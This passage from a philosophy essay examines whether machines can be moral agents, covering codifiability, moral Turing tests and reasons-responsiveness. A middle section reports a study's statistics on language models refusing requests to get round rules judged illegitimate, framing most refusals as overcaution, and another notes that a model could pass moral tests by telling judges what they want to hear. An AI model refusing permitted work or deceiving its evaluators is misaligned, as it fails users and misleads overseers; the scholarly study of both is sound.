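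The example shows that competence with a rule involves more than having the rule, even in the simplest cases. It does not show that machines cannot follow moral rules. A pocket calculator adding 2 writes 1,002 after 1,000 every time because engineers built it to continue the series as people do. This works because people agree about how to continue the series, but they agree much less about which acts are cruel.

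*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) draws on Wittgenstein to argue that people continually modify moral rules in light of values that the rules do not contain, so how an agent interprets a rule expresses its character. It concludes that a machine able to do this could always express values we dislike, and that nobody could program it in advance to be perfectly moral. This seems right, but parents face the same uncertainty with their children, and the paper recommends trying to build machines that interpret rules virtuously.

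A defender of the criterion could add a rule that every other rule must be applied in the light of its purpose. An agent that did this well would let ambulances into the park and keep joyriders out. But to apply the extra rule, it would have to work out what the ban is for and whether those purposes matter in each case. Its success would then depend mostly on its ability to recognise reasons, and it would be following rules only in a very loose sense.

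### Whether morality can be codified

Perhaps someone could write rules so detailed that applying them took no judgement at all. Morality would then be codifiable. In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell argues that it is not. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A virtuous person reliably sees what a situation requires of her, and this is a kind of knowledge.
2. If a code captured this knowledge, someone who did not share her outlook could reach her verdicts by applying the code mechanically.
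3. However carefully anyone drew up the code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would strike her as wrong, although she had not changed her mind.
4. So no code captures what she knows.

The third premise is the controversial one. Suppose she writes down that one should keep a friend's secrets unless someone's life is in danger. A friend then tells her that he has been forging his mother's signature to empty her bank account, and she decides to warn the mother. It would be odd to say that she has given up her old view of secrets, since the rule left out something she would always have taken into account. She can add an exception for theft, but other cases will require further exceptions. McDowell cannot prove that this never ends. His premise is a generalisation from the codes people have tried to write, and someone more hopeful about codes can reasonably ask for more evidence.

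Someone might also object that moral verdicts with no rule behind them would be a string of unconnected reactions. McDowell answers with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is taught to add 2 but writes 1004 after 1000. The pupil had the same formula and examples as everyone else. The rest of us continue the series consistently because we also share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If arithmetic can rest on this shared sense and still be rational, the lack of a formula is no reason to call moral judgement irrational.

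Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, use the same idea against autonomous weapons, which would choose whom to attack without a human decision in each case:

1. A machine can only apply rules of the kind that its programmers could put in a list.
2. No list of rules can capture human moral judgement.
3. So no machine can replicate human moral judgement.
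4. It is therefore morally problematic to deploy weapons that are meant to replicate it.

They support the second premise by citing Mill and Hooker as well as McDowell and others who are sceptical of moral principles. John Stuart Mill thought all rules of conduct have exceptions. Brad Hooker, a rule-consequentialist who judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would do most good, accepts that people need sensitivity and imagination to see whether a rule applies. Citing them makes the premise look less partisan. However, Hooker's concession is about applying rules, and a complete list of rules could still exist.

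Their other argument does not depend on codifiability. Purves and colleagues argue that even if a weapon made the same decisions as a good soldier, or better ones, it could not make them for the right reasons, because it has no beliefs or desires and cannot take anything to be a reason. They compare it to a soldier who enlists because he hates an ethnic group but only ever kills legitimate targets. He breaks no rule of war, but most of us would be uneasy about sending him. Like the shopkeeper, he does the permitted thing for a bad reason. The weapon has no hatred, so a closer comparison is the sociopathic soldier they also discuss, whom moral considerations do not move at all. They accept that a large enough improvement in results, such as many fewer wrongful deaths, could outweigh this objection.

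One reply to the codifiability argument is that moral principles may exist even though we cannot list them. English speakers say "a lovely old wooden table" and immediately notice something wrong with "a wooden old lovely table", but few of them can state the rule. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that morality must have a pattern of this kind. We learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, which would be a mystery if the examples had nothing in common. McDowell's supporters can agree that there is a pattern but deny that anyone could describe it without moral words. On this view, cruel acts have only their cruelty in common, and only someone who already has some grasp of cruelty can see it.

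The reply may work as a defence of moral principles, but it does little to support the rule-following criterion. An agent cannot obey a principle by consulting it if nobody can state it. At most, its judgements can conform to the principle, as our sentences conform to the rule about adjectives.

Another reply rejects the first premise of Purves and colleagues. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) grants that programs consist of step-by-step instructions, but points out that the instructions need not spell out all the principles of moral judgement. Language models are a later and clearer example. Engineers write the instructions for adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, as the model processes examples, but they do not write a rule for every kind of secret a friend might tell. Whatever the model has learned about secrets is spread across the weights.

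This also weakens Sison and Redín's claim that a machine only follows an algorithm. A shopkeeper's brain cells obey the laws of chemistry, but chemistry is not the rule he follows when he sets his prices. Similarly, we cannot tell whether considerations such as honesty guide what a language model does just from knowing that it does arithmetic on its weights. A trained model is in a sense a code, since it is a finite program that turns descriptions of cases into verdicts, but it is not the kind of code McDowell had in mind, which a person could read and apply.

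*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) questions whether a system that infers its values from labelled data about human actions can reason morally as people do. For example, a model that learned only from the judgements of Huck Finn's neighbours would probably conclude that he should turn in Jim, who is escaping slavery. Huck learned from the same neighbours, but he also got to know Jim. The objection applies to relying on labels alone, and current models learn from a far wider range of writing, including criticism of almost every society's moral views.

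The practical version of the codifiability problem is easier to defend than McDowell's. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, argues that AI agents, like human beings, will face too many kinds of situation for anyone to write rules for all of them. Any written guidance will be incomplete and ambiguous, and will need interpretation. Lazar concludes that developers need to build systems that can recognise reasons for themselves, rather than concluding, as Purves and colleagues do, that machines are incapable of moral judgement.

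### When a rule has lost its authority

A rule can be clear and apply to a case without deserving obedience. A moral agent must be able to recognise when this is so, much as children learn to tell moral rules from conventions. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models take this into account when users ask for help getting round a rule.

They began with reasons why a rule may fail to bind someone, which they drew from political philosophy and sorted into four families:

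- The authority is illegitimate. For example, a flight attendant orders a passenger to delete photographs that the airline's own policy allows.
- The content of the rule is indefensible, as when an employer bans red clothing for no reason at all.
- The application is unfair. An official fines one street vendor for having no permit and ignores dozens of others on the same block.
- The rule is sound but the situation justifies an exception, such as speeding to hospital with a child who is having an allergic reaction.

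They combined these families, and a control family of rules that do deserve compliance, with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and sports clubs. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, then wrote requests in the voice of ordinary users. Each user had to ask for help with the forbidden act, because a model could help with a complaint without taking any view of the rule. In one case, a new law makes it a crime to leave water in the desert for refugees, and a volunteer who does this wants to disable the tracking device on a truck.

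Automated checks removed cases that would have made the results hard to interpret. One check rejected any request involving forgery, because a model has a separate reason to refuse forgery. Another tested whether a politically moderate person would agree at once that the rule was unjust or the exception warranted. This check was necessary because one of the written definitions of a "justified" breach gives the example of a driver speeding through a school zone because he is late for work. Two human reviewers passed 98% of a sample of 200 finished cases.

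The final set contained 1,290 cases, of which 209 were controls. Pattison and colleagues gave them to 18 versions of models from seven families and had another model, GPT-5.4, classify the responses without telling it which model had produced each one. They counted any response without a workable way around the rule as a refusal, even if it was long and sympathetic. The models refused 95.8% of the control requests and 75.4% of the others. The ranges below cover the versions tested in each family.

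| Model family | Refusals when the rule deserved compliance | Refusals when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 66.5–94.7% | 42.0–58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 96.2% | 60.7–61.2% |
| Nemotron 3 | 90.0–96.2% | 65.0–67.7% |
| Claude 4.6 | 97.1–99.0% | 66.9–72.1% |
| GLM-5 | 96.7–98.1% | 73.2–74.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 99.5–100% | 85.2–91.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7–100% | 89.2–92.3% |

The difference between the two columns matters more than either column alone, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the controls. The GPT-5.4 models did worst by this measure, with differences of 7 to 10 percentage points. The standard Grok 4 refused least, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade good rules. Lazar therefore describes Grok as undiscriminating, although that description does not fit Grok 4 Fast, which had the largest difference of all 18 versions, at almost 36 points.

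Some refusals may have come from concern about dangerous knowledge rather than respect for the rule. An automated check in the paper flagged 57.4% of the cases with defective rules or justified exceptions as needing knowledge that someone could use for serious harm elsewhere, which does not fit Lazar's claim that helping in these cases carried no prospect of harm. Knowing how to disable a tracking device, for example, is useful to thieves as well as volunteers. The models still refused 59.6% of the unflagged requests, so dangerous knowledge is only part of the explanation. They also distinguished the unflagged requests from their matching controls better than they did the flagged ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped with 64.3% of the unflagged requests and 4.3% of their controls.

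It is also doubtful that most of the refusals were blind in the strict sense. The classifying model recorded whether each response discussed the legitimacy of the rule and whether it mentioned a separate harm. Averaged over the 18 versions, only about 14% of responses to these requests were refusals that did neither. The true figure is probably higher, because human reviewers found that the classifier too often labelled responses as doing one or the other, but 14% is far below 75%. A model that declines to falsify a child's counselling record because missing records might later hurt the child has not simply deferred to a rule.

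The models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5% of these cases, against 4.5% of the controls, and often refused to help anyway. This is the most important finding for moral agency. Pattison and colleagues take it to show that the models can reason about the authority of rules but that something overrides this ability when they decide whether to help. The 57.5% figure is probably too high, for the reason just given. It also includes responses that considered the complaint and sided with the rule, so it does not measure how often a model recognised that the rule had lost its authority.

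Across models, discussing a rule's legitimacy more often also did not mean being better at telling good rules from bad ones. The two Claude models discussed legitimacy in about 70% of all cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 32%, yet Gemini separated good rules from bad ones slightly better. A model that simply helps may have no occasion to explain why the rule is unjust, so what a model writes about a rule is a poor guide to whether it responds to the rule's defects.

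Lazar attributes the failure to post-training rather than to limited ability. Post-training is the stage at which developers shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. He blames the GPT results on OpenAI's written specification for its models, which he thinks makes them too deferential to authority. The results fit this explanation. Families of broadly similar ability behaved very differently, and letting GPT-5.4 reason before it answered made almost no difference (it helped with 9.7% of requests with reasoning and 9.9% without). But the experiment did not compare versions of one model with different post-training, so the cause remains an inference.

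If Lazar is right, developers could train models to help only when a rule doesn't deserve compliance. We would then have to ask why such a model helps, as Kant asked why the shopkeeper was honest. It might help because the rule is unjust, or only because its developers rewarded help in similar cases.

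## Tests that judge moral agency by behaviour

We cannot observe other people's thoughts directly, so we judge whether a neighbour is decent by what she says and does. If behaviour is enough evidence in her case, perhaps it should be enough for a machine, and we may not need to ask why a model helps someone evade an unjust rule. The moral Turing test applies this idea by treating behaviour as evidence of moral agency. Some philosophers go further and hold that moral agency consists only in behaving in certain ways, not in some hidden property that behaviour reveals.

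### The moral Turing test

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer, and the computer does well if the judge cannot tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the game in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). In their version, the judge may talk only about morality. The machine passes if judges identify it no more often than they would by guessing, which is about half the time.

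A machine passes the test if it answers as a human being might, even if its answer is wrong, so people who disagree about ethics can use the same pass mark. A Kantian and a utilitarian, for example, may disagree about whether to lie to spare a friend's feelings, but either answer could come from a person.

Because someone can talk well about morality and still act badly, Allen, Varner and Zinser considered a version of the test in which the judge reads pairs of descriptions of what a person and a machine actually did, with identifying details removed. But if the machine returns every lost wallet it finds and the person returns most of them, the judge may recognise the machine by its better behaviour, and the machine will then fail. To avoid this, they proposed a comparative test, in which the judge says whether one of the two is less moral than the other. The machine passes if judges do not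 rate it as the less moral one.

A machine no longer fails the comparative test for being too good, but the test has other problems. A machine can pass by doing slightly better than a habitual liar. It can also pass overall despite one terrible act among many good ones. The judges now have to apply moral standards, so the test is no longer neutral between different standards. For example, judges from the town where Huckleberry Finn grew up would probably have passed a machine that handed over an escaped slave.

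Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, argue that neither the conversational test nor the one based on descriptions examines moral action. They distinguish calling an act right from doing what is right, since someone can say that helping people is good and never help anyone. This objection is fair against the conversational test but less convincing against the test based on descriptions. Those descriptions are meant to report what the machine did, and an accurate report gives the judge evidence about its conduct.

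Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz rejected the whole approach in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016), partly because they think imitation is the wrong aim. A hospital robot might check each prescription against every other drug a patient takes, which a tired nurse sometimes forgets to do. To pass as human, the robot would sometimes have to forget too. The comparative test does not require the robot to forget, but the robot could still pass it by doing no better than the nurse.

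They also think that such tests are open to deception. The judge has only the machine's answers, so a machine can pass by learning what judges want to hear. A fraudster may talk about honesty better than an honest person does. Judges may be particularly easy to mislead about language models. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reviews research finding that emotional language, personal opinions and a confident tone make a model seem more human, and that the more an AI system seems to have a mind, the more people credit it with moral qualities.

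Finally, Arnold and Scheutz object that passing the test does not show how the machine reached its verdicts. Suppose a care robot tells a woman that her father has stopped taking his heart medicine, and the judge agrees that it should have told her. The robot may have weighed the father's privacy against his health, or it may report everything to relatives. The judge cannot tell which from this one decision, but the difference will matter when the father starts seeing someone and does not want his daughter to know. In the terms that some AI researchers now use, the test measures moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs by whatever means, but not moral competence, which requires basing those outputs on the morally relevant considerations.

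Arnold and Scheutz recommend verification instead. They want engineers to build systems whose reasoning is open to inspection and reliably predicts what the systems will do. This is a sensible demand of a care robot, but it is hard to meet with language models because nobody can simply read a model's reasoning off its weights. Verification does not settle whether something is a moral agent either, since an engineer can verify every part of a thermostat, which is not a moral agent.

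### An experiment with GPT-4

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both the identification test and the comparative test on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Models have advanced a great deal since, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the difference between the two tests' results is still instructive.

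The materials were short explanations of why an act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Aharoni and colleagues collected explanations from 68 students on an introductory philosophy course and kept the best-rated one for each act. They gave GPT-4 the same questions with a limit of 600 characters and used its first answer to each. They corrected the grammar in both sets of explanations and removed phrases such as "in my opinion", which GPT-4 used to begin almost every answer.

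The final sample was 286 American adults. At first they did not know that a computer had written any of the explanations, and only seven guessed. They read each pair of explanations side by side and compared them on ten qualities, and could choose no preference. They rated GPT-4's explanations as more virtuous, intelligent, fair, trustworthy and rational, thought they came from a better person, and agreed with them more. The explanations did not differ clearly in compassion, emotion or bias.

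GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, but by modest margins. Out of ten pairs, the typical participant judged GPT-4 more intelligent in three more pairs than they did the student, and more virtuous in only one more.

Aharoni and colleagues then told the participants that a chatbot had written one explanation in each pair and asked them to identify it. Across the ten pairs, participants were right about 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 58% for a case of arson to 82% for a case of trying on a shirt in a shop. Four in five participants were right more than half the time, so GPT-4 failed this identification test, although it had passed the comparative test with the same ten explanations.

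This may be a real case of a machine failing by answering too well, as Allen, Varner and Zinser had feared. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants who remembered one explanation as clearer and better argued might have taken that as a sign that the computer wrote it. They also mention less interesting clues. When asked how the explanations differed, 70% of participants chose word choice and 70% chose length. GPT-4's answers were longer, averaging 405 characters against 324.

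Another result suggests that participants did not identify GPT-4 mainly by the quality of its answers. They preferred its answers more strongly when the act was a moral offence, but they identified it slightly more often when the act was a breach of convention. If they had relied mostly on quality, we would expect them to identify it more often where the difference in quality was greater.

The experiment was not a full version of either test, because it did not include a conversation and nobody told GPT-4 to imitate a person. It also covered only explanations of other people's conduct. Participants judged which writer was more virtuous after reading a paragraph or two about a robbery, but someone who is honest only because it is profitable, like Kant's shopkeeper, could also write such a paragraph very well.

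### Moor's four types of ethical agent

Moor's explicit ethical agents belong to a wider classification, which helps to show what a behavioural test could pick out. He distinguishes four types, which Misselhorn illustrates as follows:

- An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one.
- An implicit ethical agent has moral values built into its design. An aircraft alarm that sounds when the plane is too near the ground reflects a concern for safety, while a slot machine designed to keep people spending has a built-in vice.
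- An explicit ethical agent bases its decisions on moral considerations, much as a chess program bases its moves on the position on the board.
- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, which means that its mental states are about things. So far only human beings belong here.

Misselhorn doubts that the watch and the alarm are agents at all, since their moral qualities come from their users and designers. Moor thought engineers should aim to build explicit ethical agents, because it is an open question whether a machine could be a full ethical agent.

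A judge who watches a machine may not be able to tell whether it is an implicit or an explicit ethical agent. Two robot vacuum cleaners might both steer round ladybirds, one because it recognises animals and has a rule against killing them, the other because it avoids all small round objects in case they jam its brush. If we put a bottle top on the carpet, only the second will steer round it. Well-chosen cases can therefore reveal more than Arnold and Scheutz's criticism might suggest, but the judge needs some idea of what else might be producing the behaviour, and tests of this kind will not show whether a robot is conscious.

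### Behaviour as what moral agency consists in

Functionalists about moral agency hold that a robot need not be conscious to be a moral agent. It needs only to behave and react in certain ways, whether or not it has the inner states that we usually take such behaviour to indicate. In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (2020), Behdadi and Munthe credit Floridi and Sanders with the clearest version of this view, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). Floridi and Sanders call it a "mind-less morality".

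They set three conditions for being an agent. A spam filter that sorts the email of a medical clinic can meet all of them:

- Interactivity: the agent and its environment act on each other. Incoming messages affect what the filter does, and the filter affects which messages the receptionist sees.
- Autonomy: the agent can change its own state without an immediate prompt from outside. Every night, when no mail is arriving, the filter recalculates how strongly each word suggests spam.
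- Adaptability: the agent's experience can change the rules by which it operates. After the receptionist rescues a message about a prescription from the junk folder, the filter stops treating "prescription" as a sign of spam.

Autonomy in this sense is much weaker than self-government, and Behdadi and Munthe rename it "independence" to avoid confusion.

Whether the filter meets the conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer takes into account. The receptionist sees messages and folders, and at her level the filter learns. The programmer also sees the formula that turns her corrections into new numbers. The formula never changes, so at his level the filter only follows a fixed rule and is not an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept that the answer varies with the level, but they don't think this makes it arbitrary. We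 can choose a level that suits our purpose, and there is then a fact about what the system does at that level.

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. The filter qualifies, because a patient may miss an appointment if it hides the reminder. To decide whether such an agent is good or evil, they propose a threshold on something we can observe at the chosen level. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the clinic receives 20,000 genuine messages a month and tolerates losing one in 1,000, or 20 messages. If we treat each month's sorting as one action, the filter is good after hiding 12 genuine messages in March but evil after hiding 31 in April.

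If the clinic then raises the limit to 40, the filter is no longer evil, although nothing about it has changed. A driver also stops speeding if the council raises the speed limit, but a driver, unlike the filter, can ask whether either limit is sensible. The three conditions do not require this ability, or any sensitivity to moral considerations. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen treat this sensitivity as separate from a system's autonomy. As Misselhorn explains, they regard an autopilot as highly autonomous but not very sensitive to ethical considerations. If the autopilot could also learn, it could be a moral agent by Floridi and Sanders's standard without being any more sensitive to them.

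Floridi and Sanders defend their account partly by arguing that requiring intentions assumes privileged access to an agent's mind, which we cannot count on in practice. We rely on observable features when we treat one another as moral agents, so they think the concept of moral agency should refer to those features.

Even if we can judge moral agency only by behaviour, it does not follow that moral agency consists of behaviour. Doctors once had to diagnose most infections from symptoms, but the infections were not the symptoms. Behdadi and Munthe point out that one can accept this limit on our knowledge without changing the concept of moral agency, as Johansson did in 2010. Johansson thinks that moral agency may well require beliefs, desires and perhaps consciousness, but that we should treat anything with the usual outward signs as if it had them. This is a policy for acting under uncertainty,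 and it allows that we might be treating a machine as a moral agent when it is not one.

### What praise and blame demand

Another argument for a behavioural standard starts from how people hold each other responsible. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson explained responsibility through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Many philosophers have concluded that a responsible agent is a fitting target of these attitudes and the practices built on them, though theories of accountability differ over what makes a target fitting. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) accepts this starting point and argues that our practices require surprisingly little of an agent.

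In Gogoshin's main example, a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents it. The man already knew he ought to keep his promise, so he learns no new reason for keeping it from his friend's resentment. The resentment may give him a reason to apologise, but his conduct was wrong because he had promised, and it would have been wrong even if his friend had never found out. According to Gogoshin, the resentment works by making it unpleasant to break promises. The man must care about his friend's disapproval to be influenced by it, but he need not respond to the moral reason at all.

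Gogoshin describes praise and blame as largely a form of conditioning, by which people "program" one another to follow rules. On this account, praise and blame cannot directly make anyone better at recognising moral reasons, and may even get in the way. Gogoshin concludes that responsible agency requires only the capacity to behave reliably as society's moral norms demand. A robot with this capacity would be a responsible agent and a member of the moral community. A higher standard would probably exclude many people who are already members.

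Gogoshin regards moral agency as a matter of degree, with moral autonomy at the upper end, and does not think designers could realistically give a robot that autonomy. Nor would a responsible robot necessarily have the rights of a being that can suffer. John Danaher and Mark Coeckelbergh argue more directly that we should treat robots according to how they behave or appear to us, because behaviour and appearance are all we have to go on with people too, whereas Gogoshin asks what standard we actually apply in our practices.

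One objection is that robots do not feel hurt by disapproval. Gogoshin grants that human beings need such feelings to learn to comply, but this account requires only the ability to comply, which engineers might produce by other means. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* similarly argues that engineers could build robots that respond to criticism and blame without feeling pain.

The broken promise also raises a more serious problem for Gogoshin. Suppose the man missed the move because he had stopped to help after a car crash. The friend still has just as many boxes to move, but he will probably stop resenting the man once he hears about the crash. In the original case, he resented the man for putting a football match before the promise. Gogoshin can reply that we often misjudge people's reasons and that blame controls behaviour better than it controls motives. Both points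 seem right, but they concern what blame can detect and achieve. People ask for excuses and accept some of them, which suggests that they demand more than compliance.

### Whether artefacts can have purposes of their own

Deborah Johnson's objection applies even to a machine that behaves perfectly. In a 2006 article, she adopts something close to the standard theory of action and argues that computers lack the necessary beliefs and desires, so nothing they do can be an action in the full sense. She still does not consider them morally neutral tools, because they are directed at certain results and so have a kind of intentionality, though it is "put into them by the intentional acts of their designers". She adds that future computers will remain products of human decisions, however independently they behave.

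The spam filter fits this description. It hides messages because the clinic wants less spam, and if the clinic stopped caring, the filter would have no stake in the matter. Calling it evil for hiding 31 messages distracts from the people who bought it and decided how many lost messages to tolerate.

Johnson's objection is less convincing when a system learns for itself. Misselhorn gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that received only the rules of the board game Go and became an expert by playing against itself. Its successor, MuZero, learned several games without being told the rules. Because the designers could not have predicted each move, Misselhorn thinks it makes sense to call such systems agents. This shows that the designers did not choose the moves, but they did choose the goal of winning, and the program cannot decide that winning does not matter. Johnson could therefore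 accept everything Misselhorn says about the moves.

She would still have to explain why it matters where a purpose comes from. A child whose parents had her so that someone would take over the family farm is no less a moral agent. As in the comparison with AIXI, the important difference is probably that the child can come to reject the purpose she was given. If so, the objection would not apply to a manufactured system that could do the same.

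Frances Grodzinsky and colleagues put more weight on the designer's responsibility. In a 2008 paper that Behdadi and Munthe discuss, they imagine a system that has changed so much that nobody can recognise its designer's original intentions in it. They argue that the designer is still responsible, because the limits built into the system strongly influenced how it changed. This may be true, but it doesn't rule out that the system is a moral agent. If a manager trains a clerk to falsify accounts, we can hold both of them responsible.

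### The charge of changing the subject

Critics can also accuse functionalists of keeping the words "moral agent" but changing their meaning. This is largely true of Floridi and Sanders. They call the spam filter "accountable" rather than responsible for hiding messages, meaning only that it is a source of good or evil, and they recommend modifying, isolating or deleting harmful programs. Most people who deny that a filter can be a moral agent would agree to delete it. They mean that it cannot act for moral reasons or deserve blame, and Floridi and Sanders have not argued that it can.

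There can be good reasons to change a word's meaning. Astronomers changed the meaning of "planet" when they found that the old use grouped unlike things together. Some functionalists want to change the meaning of "moral agent" for a practical reason. They argue that machines might one day make better moral decisions than typical humans, for example in medicine or war, and that the older concept could stop us from benefiting from those decisions. But a hospital can use a machine that makes better decisions without calling it a moral agent.

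In *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism*, Beavers (2011) fears that such changes make us lose sight of what the old words covered. We now talk of smart phones and smart cars, and the computational sense of "thinking" leaves out thoughtfulness, insight and wisdom. Something similar could happen to morality. Behdadi and Munthe see no reason why accepting moral agents without minds should lead to nihilism, and Beavers's conclusion does seem too strong, since people can use a word in two senses without forgetting either. The danger is that they will treat the two senses as interchangeable. If a clinic calls its filter a moral agent because it is interactive and adaptive, and then tells a patient that the filter is to blame for her missed appointment, the clinic has used the new meaning to support a claim that makes sense only with the old one.

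Gogoshin is less open to the charge of changing the subject, because the argument about the broken promise is meant to show what our present practices already require. If those practices require only compliance, the defenders of a more demanding standard have changed the subject instead.

### Asking how to include machines in our practices

Behdadi and Munthe think this debate has become unproductive. The two sides often use key terms differently, so it is unclear whether they are answering the same question, and neither answer gives much practical guidance. Suppose a care robot gives a patient the wrong dose. Johnson would say the robot is not a moral agent because it has no beliefs or desires, while Floridi and Sanders would probably say it is one. The hospital would still not know who should explain the mistake to the family, who should pay compensation, or whether a nurse may overrule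 the robot next time.

They propose that philosophers stop looking for the conditions of moral agency and ask instead how, and to what extent, we should include artificial entities in practices that normally assume it. This normative question allows partial answers. A hospital might require the robot to account for its decisions but not let anyone shift the blame onto it. Someone who thinks only in terms of moral agents and mere tools could easily overlook this arrangement.

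The proposal seems right about compensation, which can depend on who profits from the robot and who can insure against its mistakes. It is harder to apply to blame. Whether we should blame the robot depends partly on whether blame would be deserved, or would at least make sense to the robot, and that depends on what the robot is like. Semler's point that principled decisions about membership ultimately depend on capacities applies here too. Even the modest requirement that the robot explain itself raises the question of what it can do, because its explanation will help the family only if the considerations it mentions are the ones that led it to give that dose.

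## How the reasons-responsiveness criterion works

To find out which considerations led to an action, we have to know something about the process that produced it. That process is central to the theory of moral responsibility in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argue that people are responsible for their actions when those actions come from a process that is their own and suitably sensitive to reasons. Most later work on reasons-responsiveness develops or criticizes their account. They arrived at it partly through a puzzle about freedom, which explains some of its odder features.

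### Responsibility without alternatives

In a 1969 article, Harry Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. The principle is a natural generalisation, because we often excuse people because they had no choice. Frankfurt described cases in which someone seems responsible despite having no alternative.

Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, discusses a case in which the Devil wants Jones to keep some money. Suppose the money belongs to Jones's neighbour. Jones would furrow his brow before doing anything other than keeping it, and if the Devil sees this sign, he will make sure that Jones keeps the money. But Jones decides on his own to keep it, because he wants a holiday, so his brow stays smooth and the Devil does nothing.

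Jones could not have given the money back, yet he seems just as much to blame as an ordinary thief. The Devil played no part in what he did, and Jones would have done the same thing for the same reason without the Devil. If this is right, the principle is false. When we excuse someone who acted under hypnosis, it must be because of how the action came about, not because the person had no alternative.

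Fischer calls the freedom to do otherwise regulative control. Jones lacks it, but he has guidance control, which Fischer describes in *The Value of Moral Responsibility* (1999) as controlling one's behaviour without having control over it. A learner driver who steers right has guidance control of the car even if her instructor would have used a second steering wheel to force it right had she tried to go left.

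Critics have replied that Jones did have an alternative, since he could have furrowed his brow. Fischer thinks this alternative is too slight to matter. He argues that if Jones would not be responsible with no alternatives at all, adding the ability to twitch involuntarily could hardly make him responsible, and he compares the idea that it could to alchemy.

A harder objection concerns the link between Jones's brow and his decision. If earlier causes determine both, then, as Cohen notes in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, assuming that Jones is responsible begs the question against some philosophers, who think that nobody is responsible for an action that earlier causes determined. If nothing determines the decision, a smooth brow does not guarantee that Jones will keep the money, and he may have had a real alternative. Fischer answers that even if determinism rules out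 responsibility, it does not do so by taking away our alternatives. He describes his case as a plausibility argument, not a proof, and the dispute continues.

If Fischer is right, we cannot rule out a machine as a moral agent merely because its program and inputs determine everything it does. But we cannot rule out a thermostat on that ground either, so the theory needs to explain what guidance control involves.

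### Mechanisms, receptivity and reactivity

Fischer and Ravizza call the process that actually leads to an action its mechanism. Ordinary deliberation is one kind of mechanism, and habit is another. An agent has guidance control of an action if it comes from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. (A mechanism is her own, roughly, if she has come to take responsibility for what it produces.)

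To find out whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we imagine other situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates. Similarly, a smoke alarm works if it would go off in a fire, even though it would stay silent if somebody took out the battery. In Jones's case, we might imagine that his neighbour needs the money for an operation and consider what Jones's ordinary deliberation would then have led him to do. We leave out the Devil, because his interference would be a different mechanism. Jones's deliberation may be responsive to reasons even though Jones could not have acted differently.

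Fischer stresses that these imagined situations were not options for Jones. They matter only because they show what the actual process was like, just as a smoke alarm may be a good one even if the house never catches fire.

Responding to a reason has two parts, receptivity and reactivity. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise which reasons there are and how strong they are. Reactivity is the capacity to choose and act in line with them. A dieter who knows he ought to refuse a second slice of cake but eats it anyway has recognised the reason without reacting to it.

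Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three degrees of responsiveness. In each, a sufficient reason to do otherwise is one strong enough to justify acting differently.

- Strong responsiveness: if there were sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same kind of mechanism operated, the agent would recognise the reason, choose accordingly and do otherwise.
- Weak responsiveness: there is at least one possible situation in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason and does otherwise because of it.
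- Moderate responsiveness: there is a range of possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the agent recognises sufficient reasons to do otherwise. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral. In at least one situation, the agent also does otherwise because of the reason.

Strong responsiveness is too strict a requirement for responsibility. Jones has sufficient reason to return the money and keeps it anyway, so his actual conduct already shows that he is not strongly responsive. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, neither Jones nor anyone else who acted against a sufficient reason would be responsible, and nearly every wrongdoer would have an excuse.

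### The dispatcher

In one example of the test, a dispatcher at a small courier firm has one van and has promised to deliver a bookcase at three o'clock. Breaking the promise would cost the firm £50 in refunds and lost goodwill. The only other job can wait, so there is no reason to break the promise.

Suppose three different people could hold this post. The rule-follower follows the company's rule to keep every promised delivery unless another customer marks a job as a medical emergency. The strategist does whatever earns the firm the most money. The third dispatcher responds to reasons, including moral ones. All three send the bookcase, so an observer couldn't tell them apart today. The table shows what each would do if one thing were different.

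| Change in the situation | Rule-follower | Strategist | Reasons-responsive dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer offers £200 extra to have a piano moved at three | Keeps the promise | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| A hospital needs blood for an operation, marks the job as a medical emergency and pays £200 extra | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it |
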